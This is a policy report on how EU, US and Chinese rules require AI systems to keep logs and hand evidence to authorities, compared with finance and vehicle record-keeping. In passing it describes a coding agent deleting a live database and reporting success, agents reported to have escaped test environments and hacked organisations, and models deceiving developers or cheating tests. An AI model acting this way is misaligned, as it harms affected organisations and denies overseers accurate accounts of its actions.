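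A company that must keep a log for six months presumably breaches Articles 19 and 26 if it changes entries during that time, because keeping an altered version does not fulfil the retention duty. But that duty does not require the company to make alterations detectable. The bank could comply by storing the log in an ordinary database and leaving it alone, and an inspector could not independently confirm that it had.

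Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity and to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. This plausibly covers intruders who tamper with the log, because Article 12 makes logging part of the system's design and an intruder who can erase their traces has impaired that function. It doesn't cover tampering by the bank, which is neither unauthorised nor a third party in its own database. Passwords, access controls and backups might satisfy Article 15 while still letting the bank rewrite the whole log.

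Article 14, on human oversight, better supports interpretability because it requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and intervene. Janssen considers this a stronger basis than Article 12 for records that people can understand, since a company cannot use a log to show that oversight was effective if the log doesn't show whether anyone could have intervened. But Janssen does not claim that the Act mandates a particular format, and Beshane points out that logging by itself does not satisfy Article 14. The article does little to support integrity, because overseers mostly work for the deployer and watch the system while it runs, so they need less protection against later edits.

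Article 12's three purposes partly support completeness, but the article does not require a second record or any other means of proving that no entries are missing. It requires some attribution only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified a match.

The European draft standard may offer the best textual argument for integrity. Its definition of traceability calls for logs from which an authority can verify that a system matched the version on the market, and an authority cannot verify much from a record that the provider could have rewritten. The provider could answer that the definition concerns what the log contains, and that the authority can compare the log with other evidence. Drafters who want tamper-evidence can also require it explicitly. Zhao cites a September 2026 draft that does this for audit records, though it creates no legal duty.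 The draft comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet.

Even if the final European standard explicitly required tamper-evidence, providers would not have to adopt it, because they may show by other means that they comply with the Act. But a provider that chose an editable log would lose the presumption of compliance and would have to explain to an authority why its records can be trusted. Until the standard includes such a requirement, a provider with an editable log has the better legal argument, because the Act requires logs to be useful for monitoring and leaves outsiders largely dependent on the company's word that they are intact.

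## Existing record-keeping rules in finance, road transport and China

Under some older rules, outsiders depend less on a company's word than they do under the EU AI Act. Finance and road transport rules specify in much more detail what companies must record, and finance rules also restrict how companies may change their records. China's logging rules are closer to the AI Act, because they set a minimum for how long companies must keep logs but specify little of what the logs must contain.

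### US broker-dealer records

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates broker-dealers, which are firms that trade securities for their customers or for themselves. SEC Rule 17a-3 lists the records these firms must create, and Rule 17a-4 (eCFR, *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*) governs how they must keep those records.

A broker-dealer must list its purchases and sales every day and keep the lists for six years. It must also write a memorandum of each customer order, with the terms, the times of receipt and execution, and any change or cancellation, and keep it for three years. It must keep all communications about its business, including those between employees, for three years as well. It therefore cannot discard a business message because its own risk analysis rated the message as unimportant, whereas Article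 12 gives an AI provider some discretion to leave out records on that basis.

Firms that store these records electronically once had to use a format that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as WORM ("write once, read many"). In 2022 the SEC amended the rule to allow either WORM or an audit trail. The audit trail must preserve every change and deletion, its date and time, the identity of any individual who made it, and enough information to recreate the original record.

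Either option would make it hard for an employee to secretly raise a fraud score from 0.71 to 0.78 after a complaint. WORM storage would block the change, and an audit trail would keep the old score and the employee's name. However, the firm runs the storage system itself, and the rule does not require it to give an outsider a copy or hash of the records, so its managers might still be able to falsify them. The rule also requires automatic checks that the storage process is complete and accurate, but these would not catch an event that the software never recorded.

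The firm must be able to produce any record immediately for the SEC, the industry's self-regulatory bodies or a state securities regulator. A senior executive or someone unaffiliated with the firm must also promise in writing to supply the records if the firm fails to. The rule gives customers no right to inspect the records.

Rule 17a-4 also covers records kept on another company's servers. The AI Act's duties may not apply in that situation, because they cover only logs under a company's control. Under Rule 17a-4, the broker-dealer remains responsible for its records wherever they are. The storage company must file an undertaking with the SEC confirming that the records belong to the broker-dealer and agreeing to help with inspections, or at least not obstruct them.

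### EU algorithmic trading records

The EU's financial markets directive, MiFID II, sets stricter timing rules for high-frequency trading, in which software places and cancels orders within fractions of a second. Article 17 requires firms to store accurate, time-ordered records of all their orders, including cancellations, executions and quotations, and to give them to the national financial supervisor on request. Technical standards under the directive require firms to keep the records for five years and to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of universal time. The records must also identify the person or algorithm responsible for each investment decision, so a supervisor can trace an order to a specific program.

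A separate EU regulation requires investment firms to keep records from which the supervisor can reconstruct each key stage of a transaction. The supervisor must be able to see both a correction and the original content, and nobody may be able to alter the record in any other way. This is close to a legal requirement for tamper-evidence, although each firm can choose its technique.

Order records don't show why an algorithm bought or sold. MiFID II partly makes up for this by letting the supervisor demand a description of the firm's strategies, trading limits and risk controls. The supervisor can then compare what the algorithm did with what the firm designed it to do.

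### Reasons for refusing credit

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses a credit application must give the applicant the main reasons or explain how to request them. According to *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026), the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". For 25 months after notifying a consumer of its decision, the lender must keep the application, the information it used and the stated reasons. Regulation B doesn't specifically require lenders to protect these records from alteration. Bank regulators can inspect the file, but the applicant receives only the reasons.

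In 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, warned lenders using AI not to pick reasons from Regulation B's sample form unless they were the real reasons. The Bureau withdrew that guidance in May 2025. But as Guda and colleagues point out, Regulation B itself requires the reasons to be accurate, and the 2026 amendments left that requirement unchanged.

The law does not require lenders to log an agent's steps, but a lender can hardly describe the real factors without some record of them. Guda and colleagues ran into this problem when they used agents to check the identities of applicants for a consumer credit product. The agents resolved about four in five cases on the same day. An internal audit then found that the tool-call logs could not be matched to their cases. The agents had also relied on an outdated policy document, so they required extra checks for customers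 who no longer needed them.

None of the agent frameworks in that project produced a record of each decision that could support a refusal notice. The team had to add its own recording, and found that messages between agents were more useful as the basic unit of evidence than individual model calls. This is one team's account of its own product, so it can't show how common the problem is. But the problem would be unsurprising wherever engineers design logs for finding bugs, since they can fix a bug without knowing which customer it affected.

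Banking supervisors have not filled this gap. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators revised their guidance on managing the risks of models, but excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must manage the risks of these systems under their general risk procedures.

### Prompts, outputs and agent actions as records

As of August 2026, neither the SEC nor FINRA, the self-regulatory body for broker-dealers, had set record-retention rules specifically for AI, according to PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026). A panel of securities lawyers and compliance specialists cited in the article said that existing duties generally apply whether a person or an AI system does the work.

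That principle settles some cases. In *AI compliance* (Diana, Craparo and colleagues, 2026), a discussion among lawyers and a records specialist, Craparo says that an output is probably a record if it is evidence that the firm followed a compliance procedure. A draft that an employee edits and saves elsewhere may not be one. FINRA's guidance treats a chatbot's conversations with the public as communications, and Diana thinks it is hard to argue that firms need not keep them.

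The unsettled cases are mostly internal. An employee who asks a chatbot about a bond might be sending a business communication, which the firm must keep, or doing something more like a web search. The distinction matters because firms often keep only the final version of a document but must keep the communications that led up to it. Instructions between agents that work for employees raise the same uncertainty, because they resemble internal memos in content but have no human author or reader.

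Diana says that many financial firms accept more risk than usual here because their lawyers do not want to obstruct the use of AI. Some keep chatbot exchanges in their ordinary office software for longer than normal, without moving them into a WORM archive. The firms can then search the exchanges if a regulator later decides that they were records, but this may not satisfy Rule 17a-4's storage requirements.

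### The loan agent under the finance rules

Regulation B would apply to a personal loan if the bank lent to consumers in the United States, but Rule 17a-4 and MiFID II's trading rules would not. Suppose the bank did lend there, and its letter of 14 March 2028 gave the unpaid €240 bill as the reason for the refusal. The fuller of the two sample logs would show that the fraud agent's warning of an address mismatch led to the refusal instead, so an accurate letter would have to mention the address.

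With the shorter log, the bank could not tell which reason was true. It might still send a plausible letter that would be hard to disprove. Regulation B therefore gives the bank a reason to record the deciding rule and the replies it received, even though the regulation mentions neither.

The bank would still have to hold the application file when the applicant complains in December 2028, because the 25-month retention period runs until April 2030. The duty covers the fraud agent's warning, because the bank used it, but not the address data that the fraud firm did not share with the bank.

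If lawmakers applied the trading rules to lending, the bank would have to keep the sequence of events until 2033 and identify the program or person behind the refusal. The SEC's audit trail would preserve any later edits. Even together, these records would not show whether the fraud agent had the right address.

### Recorders in automated vehicles

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without constant driver supervision. It requires a data storage system that writes an entry when the automated system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, begins or ends an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision, or fails severely. The list has also covered lane changes since an amendment allowed these systems to make them. Each entry includes the type of event, the reason where relevant, and the date and time.

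These entries mainly help establish whether the driver or the system was in control. They would show that the car started an emergency manoeuvre at 10:02:14, but not what its sensors had detected.

The regulation requires adequate protection against manipulation, including erasure, but does not prescribe a technique. The data must survive a serious crash, and investigators must be able to read it through a standard interface. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. According to a note in the regulation, 2,500 entries correspond to about six months of use.

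National law determines who may have the data. Germany's Road Traffic Act also requires the data to be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. The car's owner must arrange for the data to be given to people who need it for a legal claim over the accident. An injured cyclist can therefore obtain the data, but neither Rule 17a-4 nor Regulation B would let a rejected borrower obtain the equivalent records.

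In June 2026, UN members adopted a broader regulation on automated driving, which also requires a recorder. UN News (2026) reported that the recorder must make safety-relevant data available for oversight. UN vehicle regulations usually take effect about six months after adoption, so this one will probably start to apply in early 2027. It is numbered 185 and covers cars, buses, lorries and other vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The UN also adopted a parallel technical regulation for countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft of this parallel regulation required the system not to cause a collision but set no numerical performance limits.

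Good records matter more under this approach because regulators rely less on a fixed test before sale. A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes more reliance on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented safety case and monitoring on the road.

The new recorder may also record images. A correction to the draft made them mandatory for the seven seconds before and after a triggering event, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The drafters revised the recording specifications again before the vote, so the final details may differ. With images, an investigator could see the obstacle as well as when the car braked.

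Car suppliers object to the volume of data. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) warns that storing non-essential data would raise cloud costs. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reported that in May the UN's working group was still planning guidance on what "readily accessible" data means.

US crash reporting rules instead apply once a crash has happened. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration first ordered companies to report crashes of automated vehicles in 2021. The June 2025 version gives them five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those with a death or a deployed airbag, if the automated system was active within 30 seconds of the impact. Companies state on the form whether video and other data exist, but the order does not require a particular recorder. The agency can request the data afterwards if the company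 recorded and kept it.

### China's log duties

China's general duty to keep logs comes from its Cybersecurity Law. Article 23 of the amended law, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), requires network operators to record the operational status of their networks and any security incidents. They must keep the relevant logs for at least six months, the same minimum as in the EU. The article also requires them to prevent tampering with network data but doesn't specify how. Article 30 requires them to help police and security agencies that are investigating crimes.

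China's duty to keep network logs covers more companies than the AI Act's logging duty, because it does not depend on whether a use is high-risk. If the coding agent's provider ran it as an online service in China, the provider would have to keep these logs. But a network log may show only when the agent connected to the retailer's server, and the law does not expressly require a record of the command that deleted the database.

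China's rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, add a narrower duty to keep logs. Article 9, as translated in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), lets a provider supply content without a visible label if the user asks for it and the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling. The provider must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months. An authority that finds an unlabelled fake video might use these logs to trace the person who requested it. The rules forbid anyone to maliciously alter or delete the labels, but do not protect the logs in the same way.

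China added rules for AI companions on 15 July 2026. They apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, but not to work assistants or customer service. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers must retain network logs "as required by law", which seems to mean the existing six-month retention rule. Providers must also keep records of any major safety risk they discover. Under the full text, translated into Japanese in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), users can delete their chat histories and providers must cooperate with official inspections. If a user deletes a harmful conversation, the remaining network log may not show what the companion said.

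China has so far issued mainly policy on AI agents. In May 2026, three government bodies issued guidelines that propose to "explore" blockchain and similar technologies for making agents' behaviour verifiable and traceable in key uses. The guidelines, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, do not create a duty to keep agent logs. In July, a national standards committee issued security guidelines for organisations that use agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* (2026).

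### The rules compared

| Rule | Events recorded | Retention | Protection against alteration | Who may inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Trades, orders, business communications | 3 or 6 years for most | Unalterable storage or an audit trail | SEC, self-regulatory bodies, state regulators |
| EU high-frequency trading rules | All orders, cancellations, executions and quotations | 5 years | Corrections must be visible; no other changes possible | Financial supervisor |
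| US Regulation B | Application, information used, reasons for refusal | 25 months for consumers | None specified | Bank regulators; the applicant gets the reasons |
| UN Regulation 157 | Changes of control, emergency manoeuvres, collisions, failures | Until overwritten; six months of use as a guide | Adequate protection, technique left open | Depends on national law |
| US crash reporting order | Crashes, reported after the event | No period for vehicle data | None specified | Road safety agency |
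| China's Cybersecurity Law | Network status and security incidents | At least 6 months | General duty to prevent tampering | Authorities, including police |
| China's labelling rules | Requests for content without visible labels | At least 6 months | None for the logs | Authorities |

### Whether AI rules can copy them

Much of what the finance rules require does not depend on what a trade is, so lawmakers could apply it to AI companies without defining an AI decision. They could let companies choose between unalterable storage and an audit trail, as the SEC does, and require them to keep records for several years and hand them over immediately when asked. They could also copy the SEC's rules for outside storage companies. These changes would address many of the weaknesses in the AI Act's rules on how long records are kept and whether they can be altered.

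The main objection is that an agent's decisions are hard to log as separate events. A trade has a price, a time and two parties, and a lane change has a beginning and an end, but an agent's decision may take shape over dozens of steps. Two engineers could read the coding agent's whole transcript and still disagree about when it "decided" that the live database was old test data. If a law required only a record of every decision, companies would have to choose what that meant, much as they do under Article 12.

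This objection holds for an agent's reasoning but is much weaker for its actions. The finance rules require a record of a trader's order, which has definite contents and a definite time, but not of the moment when the trader decides to place it. A tool call is similar, because the command that deleted the database had an exact text, a sender and a recipient. The loan agent's requests, the replies it received and its refusal are equally distinct. A law could name these events, and Guda and colleagues' experience with messages between agents suggests this would be more useful than logging each model call.

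Such a list would work less well for an agent that does most of its work internally. A hiring agent might read 200 applications and produce one ranking, so the log would contain the applications and the ranking but little about how the agent ranked them. Regulation 157 has the same limitation, which the images planned for newer vehicles address by capturing more of the context around an event. For agents, the equivalent would be keeping the full transcript whenever something important happens.

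The trigger is hard to choose. A car can detect a collision, but the bank's software cannot detect a wrongful refusal, and the coding agent would have reported its deletion as a success. It would therefore be safer to preserve the transcript after every refusal or destructive command, whether or not anyone has noticed harm. That would mean storing many records of sound decisions, which would reduce privacy.

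The rules would also be easier to copy for lending than for general agents. Broker-dealers have to register with the SEC, and carmakers need approval or must certify their vehicles, so regulators know whom to inspect. A bank's financial supervisor could enforce similar duties for a loan agent. But the coding agent can work for a retailer one day and a hospital the next, and a rule written for either sector might not cover the company that controls its logs. Lawmakers would first have to decide which providers of such agents to cover and which authority should inspect them, and the older rules give little guidance on either question.

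## When authorities can obtain logs and incident reports

A public authority can get evidence about an AI system by asking the company for it, receiving an incident report that the company is legally required to send, or inspecting the company. These routes don't give the public routine access to the records. The loan applicant and the retailer can complain, but they would usually need help from an authority or a court to find out what the system recorded.

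### Requests about high-risk systems

Article 21 of the EU AI Act is the main rule on access to logs. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 21*, an online copy of the text, says that the provider of a high-risk system must respond to a "reasoned request" from an authority by giving it access to the automatic logs that the provider controls. The provider must also supply the information and documentation the authority needs to check compliance with the high-risk requirements. For uses such as lending, both duties start in December 2027.

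A supervisor that has received a complaint from a rejected applicant could easily give reasons for its request. It would have more difficulty justifying a request for six months of logs to look for problems nobody yet suspects, because Article 78 limits authorities to data strictly necessary for their work.

Article 21 names only providers. If an employer runs a hiring tool on its own servers, the tool's vendor may have no logs to hand over. But the authority can probably demand them from the employer, because Article 74, in the European Commission's edition, extends the EU's general market surveillance powers to everyone the Act regulates, including deployers such as the employer. Those powers include demanding relevant documents and data.

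Article 74 also gives authorities full access to a provider's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data, as far as their task requires. To see the source code, an authority must show that it needs the code to assess compliance, and that tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient. None of this material would include the loan application of 14 March 2028, so the supervisor would still need the log.

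Article 21 does not suspend routine deletion of logs, so if an authority receives a complaint about a hiring tool after seven months, the logs it needs may already be gone.

### Fundamental rights bodies and confidentiality

Some public bodies, such as an equality body investigating a hiring tool, enforce rights like non-discrimination but are not market surveillance authorities. The original Article 77 let them request documentation directly. Under the amended version, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 77*, they request it through the market surveillance authority, which must grant access and, where necessary, obtain the material from the provider or deployer without undue delay.

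The new procedure adds a step, during which the retention period keeps running. But the amended article covers "any information or documentation", while the old one mentioned only documentation. A log is more clearly information than documentation, so the equality body now has a stronger case for seeing logs. It also keeps any powers it has under other laws.

If the documents aren't enough to determine whether someone broke the law, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests. A test could show whether the hiring tool ranks two applications differently when only the applicant's name differs.

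Authorities must keep what they obtain confidential. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, they must protect trade secrets and source code, secure the data, and delete it as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. The bank's log needs this protection because it describes other customers and may reveal how to evade the bank's fraud checks. But confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking how the authority read the log, and if the applicant sues two years later, the authority may have deleted its copy.

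Individuals have two weaker rights, described in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article doesn't guarantee an investigation. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision based on most kinds of listed high-risk system can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The bank might therefore have to tell the applicant about the fraud warning, but it would not have to show them the log entry that proves it.

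### Requests about general-purpose models

The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has separate powers over providers of general-purpose models. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. The providers' duties began a year earlier, and during that year the AI Office held what the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with them.

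Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can ask these providers for the documentation that the Act requires, or for any additional information it needs to assess their compliance. It must state the purpose of the request, the information it wants, the deadline and the possible fines. A scientific panel that advises the AI Office can also ask the Commission to send a request.

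The "additional information" that the Commission can request could include transcripts of what a model did, but the Commission would have to explain how they relate to one of the provider's duties. The Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but its articles on general-purpose models contain no similar rule. The Commission can therefore ask for transcripts that exist, but a provider that routinely deletes them has not necessarily broken a rule.

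The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Commission to evaluate a model if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API or to its source code. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* covers the detailed rules on access and on selecting experts, which took effect on 10 August 2026. Like other tests, an evaluation would not establish what the model did in a particular run.

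Under the amended Article 75 published by the European Commission, a national authority can ask the AI Office to enforce access to information about a model if it has made all appropriate efforts to get that information and cannot finish investigating a high-risk system without it. The Office must then supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days. This could work well for documents about the model's known faults, but it would be too slow for the model maker's copy of one loan decision if the maker deletes such copies after 30 days.

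### Inspections

National authorities can inspect on site under general EU product law, and Article 74 of the AI Act lets them do some checks remotely. The AI Office has its own inspection powers over the systems it supervises. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office* gives the procedure.

The Office can send a company a simple request for information. The company may decline to answer, but any answer it gives must be correct. The Office can instead demand the information by a formal decision. It can do either on its own initiative or after a complaint, even before it opens an investigation.

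Officials can copy records, and they can seal premises, books or records for as long as the inspection requires. If national law requires a court's permission to enter, the court checks that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but it cannot review whether the inspection is necessary. The police may help if the company obstructs the officials.

The powers to seal records and to order a company to retain data are probably the most useful for preserving logs, provided the Office acts early. The power of entry covers only premises in the EU, so the Office may be unable to physically reach an American company's servers, though it can still demand the data. Article 75a concerns AI systems, and Articles 91 and 92 give the Commission no comparable right to enter the offices of a company it is investigating only as a model provider.

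### Fines for withholding or losing evidence

Failing to keep logs can bring a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover under the Act. The Act's highest fine, 7% of turnover, is often misquoted as the penalty, but it applies only to banned practices. The European Commission lists nine of these, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work, and none concerns record-keeping.

| Breach | Maximum fine |
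|---|---|
| Using or supplying AI for a banned practice | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| Failing to meet a provider's or deployer's duties for a high-risk system, including logging | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving national authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information about a system | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Breaching the rules for general-purpose models, or failing to answer the Commission's request properly | €15 million or 3% |

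For large companies, the limit is whichever of the two figures is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million for failing to keep logs, or up to €700 million for a banned practice. For small and medium-sized companies, Article 99 sets the limit at the lower figure. If the retailer had a turnover of €2 million and became responsible for a high-risk hiring tool, its maximum fine for a logging failure would be €60,000.

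The table's last row comes from the European Commission's *Article 101*, which penalizes a misleading answer about a model as heavily as a breach of the underlying rules. For high-risk systems, a misleading answer falls in the 1% tier. A bank that gave its supervisor an edited log would risk that fine, but it would probably also have breached its duty to keep the original log, and that breach falls in the 3% tier.

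The 3% tier in Article 99 covers deployers, who must tell the provider about serious incidents, but it does not list Article 73, which requires the provider to tell the authority. Each country therefore has to decide how to punish a provider that fails to report a serious incident. The exception is companies under the AI Office, because Article 75c, added by the 2026 amendment, lets the Office apply the 3% tier to any infringement.

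The Office can also charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses to comply with measures such as an inspection or a formal demand for information. For the company with €10 billion in annual turnover, that would be up to about €1.4 million a day. The Office has five years to impose a fine, so it could still punish an infringement long after the six-month minimum for keeping the relevant logs had passed.

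### Duties to report incidents

Authorities can receive incident reports without knowing what to ask for. The four main sets of reporting rules are Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act as amended in 2026. The state laws cover developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

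| Rule | Main triggers | Deadline | Must the company preserve or hand over the logs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | A high-risk system causes death, serious harm, major infrastructure disruption or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement | The report need not include logs. The authority can request them under Article 21 |
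| EU code of practice | A model with systemic risk contributes to similar harm or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach | The company keeps its incident documentation for five years, but need not attach full logs |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Neither |
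| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same kind of incident | 72 hours | Neither |

According to the European Commission's edition, the deadlines in Article 73 run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident. The provider must report sooner if it establishes a likely causal link before the deadline. Suppose a dispatch system ranks an emergency call too low, the caller dies, and the ambulance service learns of the error on 3 February 2029. The authority should have a report by 13 February and must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving it.

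The ambulance service would first have to contact the system's provider. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that, under the Commission's draft guidance, a deployer takes over the provider's duties if it cannot reach the provider, including when it gets no answer within 24 hours. This rule could save time, and it could also preserve evidence, because the deployer may hold the only logs.

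Some companies report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73, because other EU laws already require equivalent reports. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* gives the example of critical infrastructure covered by the EU's cybersecurity directive. The first report may therefore go to an authority that cannot request the AI system's logs under Article 21.

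Article 73 does not list what a report must contain, though the provider's investigation must include a risk assessment and corrective action. The article's limit on altering the system does not mention logs, so a provider could argue that it may still delete old ones. Deleting them while an authority is investigating would be risky.

The code of practice comes closest to requiring the evidence behind a report. Providers sign it voluntarily to show how they meet the Act's binding duty to track, document and report serious incidents. Their reports should set out the chain of events, the model's involvement and an analysis of the causes, including the outputs that led to the incident and the inputs that produced them. A provider can hardly write that analysis without consulting its transcripts, but it chooses which parts to describe, and an outsider cannot check that choice without seeing the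 rest of the transcripts.

California's reports are much shorter. They go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and need only give the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. New York requires a similarly brief report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Brief reports are reasonable as a first warning, especially with a 72-hour deadline, but they are a poor basis for working out what happened unless the state follows up.

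The definition of a critical safety incident also excludes many events that would interest an investigator. In California, stealing a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or losing control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The definition also covers certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. If an AI agent broke into another company's systems and injured nobody, the incident might meet none of these conditions, though it could count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU code.

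California and New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report, and New York can fine up to $3 million for a repeat violation. California exempts the reports from its public records law. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary. The summary may show how often incidents happen, but it will not let outsiders check individual reports.

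### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's new powers over general-purpose models had their first public test in autumn 2026, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, says the AI Office sent formal requests for information because it thought the documents the companies had disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

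Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission also wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies from both companies. Bloomberg's sources said proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January. They also said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, although lawyers disagree on whether the Act's research exemption covers the tests.

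The Commission can already request transcripts under Article 91 if it needs them to judge whether the companies assessed their risks properly, so formal proceedings would matter more for possible fines than for access to evidence. It can also fine a company for an incomplete or misleading reply. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond. The implementing rules also cover access to the Commission's file and the protection of confidential information, so the public may learn the outcome without seeing the transcripts.

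The requests show that the Commission does not have to accept a company's voluntary account as complete, but not that it can verify the replies. If a company left part of an agent's run out of its reply, the Commission might not notice without a matching record from one of the hacked organisations.

### What an authority could obtain in the two examples

| | Loan refusal, March 2028 | Deleted database |
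|---|---|---|
| Authority | The bank's financial supervisor | The AI Office for the software company; a national authority for the retailer |
| Log or transcript | The bank's log, on a reasoned request | No specific right to it under the high-risk rules |
| Documentation | The agent's technical file and development data | The model's documentation, under Article 91 |
| Other companies' records | Relevant information about the model, through the AI Office; the fraud firm's records are uncertain | The retailer can volunteer its own server log |
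| Incident report | Probably none | Probably none |

The loan column assumes that the high-risk rules already apply to the agent. The supervisor could then ask the bank for the log of 14 March, citing the applicant's complaint as its reason. It would not have to wait for an incident report, which the bank would probably not have to file. If the applicant alleged ethnic discrimination, an equality body could also seek the log through the supervisor.

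The fraud firm's records would be harder to get. Article 21 doesn't apply to the firm if its agent is not high-risk. The supervisor could try the general power to demand information from companies that the Act regulates, but the firm could reply that its data isn't relevant to any duty it owes under the Act. The supervisor would have a stronger case if the fraud agent counted as part of the bank's high-risk system. The firm may also have deleted the entries by December.

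In the coding case, the AI Office can order the software company to explain its agent and retain data, even though the agent is not high-risk. But the Office can use these powers only to check compliance with the Act, and deleting a customer's database by mistake may not breach any duty in it. If the retailer complained to its national authority, that authority could ask the AI Office to assess the matter. The request would have to name the provisions the company had allegedly infringed, and the Office could take up to four months to say whether it would act.

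The retailer would probably do better to save its own server log, ask the software company for the transcript at once, and seek a court order if the company refuses, as the publishers suing OpenAI did.

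## What frontier AI laws and bills demand as evidence

The coding agent isn't a high-risk system, but the model inside it may be a frontier model, which a separate group of laws covers. These laws apply to the company that develops the model, regardless of how customers use it. They mostly require evidence about the model itself, and rarely require records of what it did in a particular use.

### Evidence about a model and records of its use

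Evidence about a model describes what it can do, what it tends to do, and how its developer manages the dangers. It includes test results, risk reports, and safety frameworks (documents in which a company explains how it finds and limits its models' risks). A risk report might state that a model completed 31 of 50 hacking exercises and that the company added safeguards as a result. A record of use, such as a log or a transcript, describes what the model did in a particular run.

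In US bills, "transparency" usually refers to evidence about models. In a commentary on an earlier federal draft, the Institute for Law & AI explains that the word means publishing safety frameworks and model cards, which accompany a model's release and describe its capabilities. A company could publish both without keeping any transcripts.

Some evidence describes a model's general behaviour but comes from records of its use. For example, a company that reports that its agents exceeded their instructions 40 times last quarter had to count the cases from such records. An outsider can check the figure only if the records still exist and the company will show them.

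### The EU code of practice

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test their models and to assess and reduce the risks. The voluntary code of practice details how they can do this. The European Commission has approved the code, and its signatories include OpenAI, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

A signatory must give the AI Office a model report by the time it releases the model. The report describes the model and its expected behaviour, the tests and their results, the safeguards, and the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. For its most capable models, the company must normally update the report at least every six months.

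The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the Office can ask for more. These samples record what the model did, though only in tests. Five samples are enough to show what a test looked like but too few to reliably catch rare problems. If the model cheated in ten of a test's 1,000 runs without the company noticing, five random samples would include at least one of those ten only about 5% of the time.

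The code comes closest to requiring logs in its measure on monitoring after release. The measure lists ways a company can gather information, including privacy-preserving logging of the model's inputs and outputs, and monitoring written reasoning that users cannot see. The list also includes user feedback, rewards for people who report faults, and watching public forums for signs of misuse. A company can choose among these methods, so it could follow the measure without keeping transcripts of its customers' runs.

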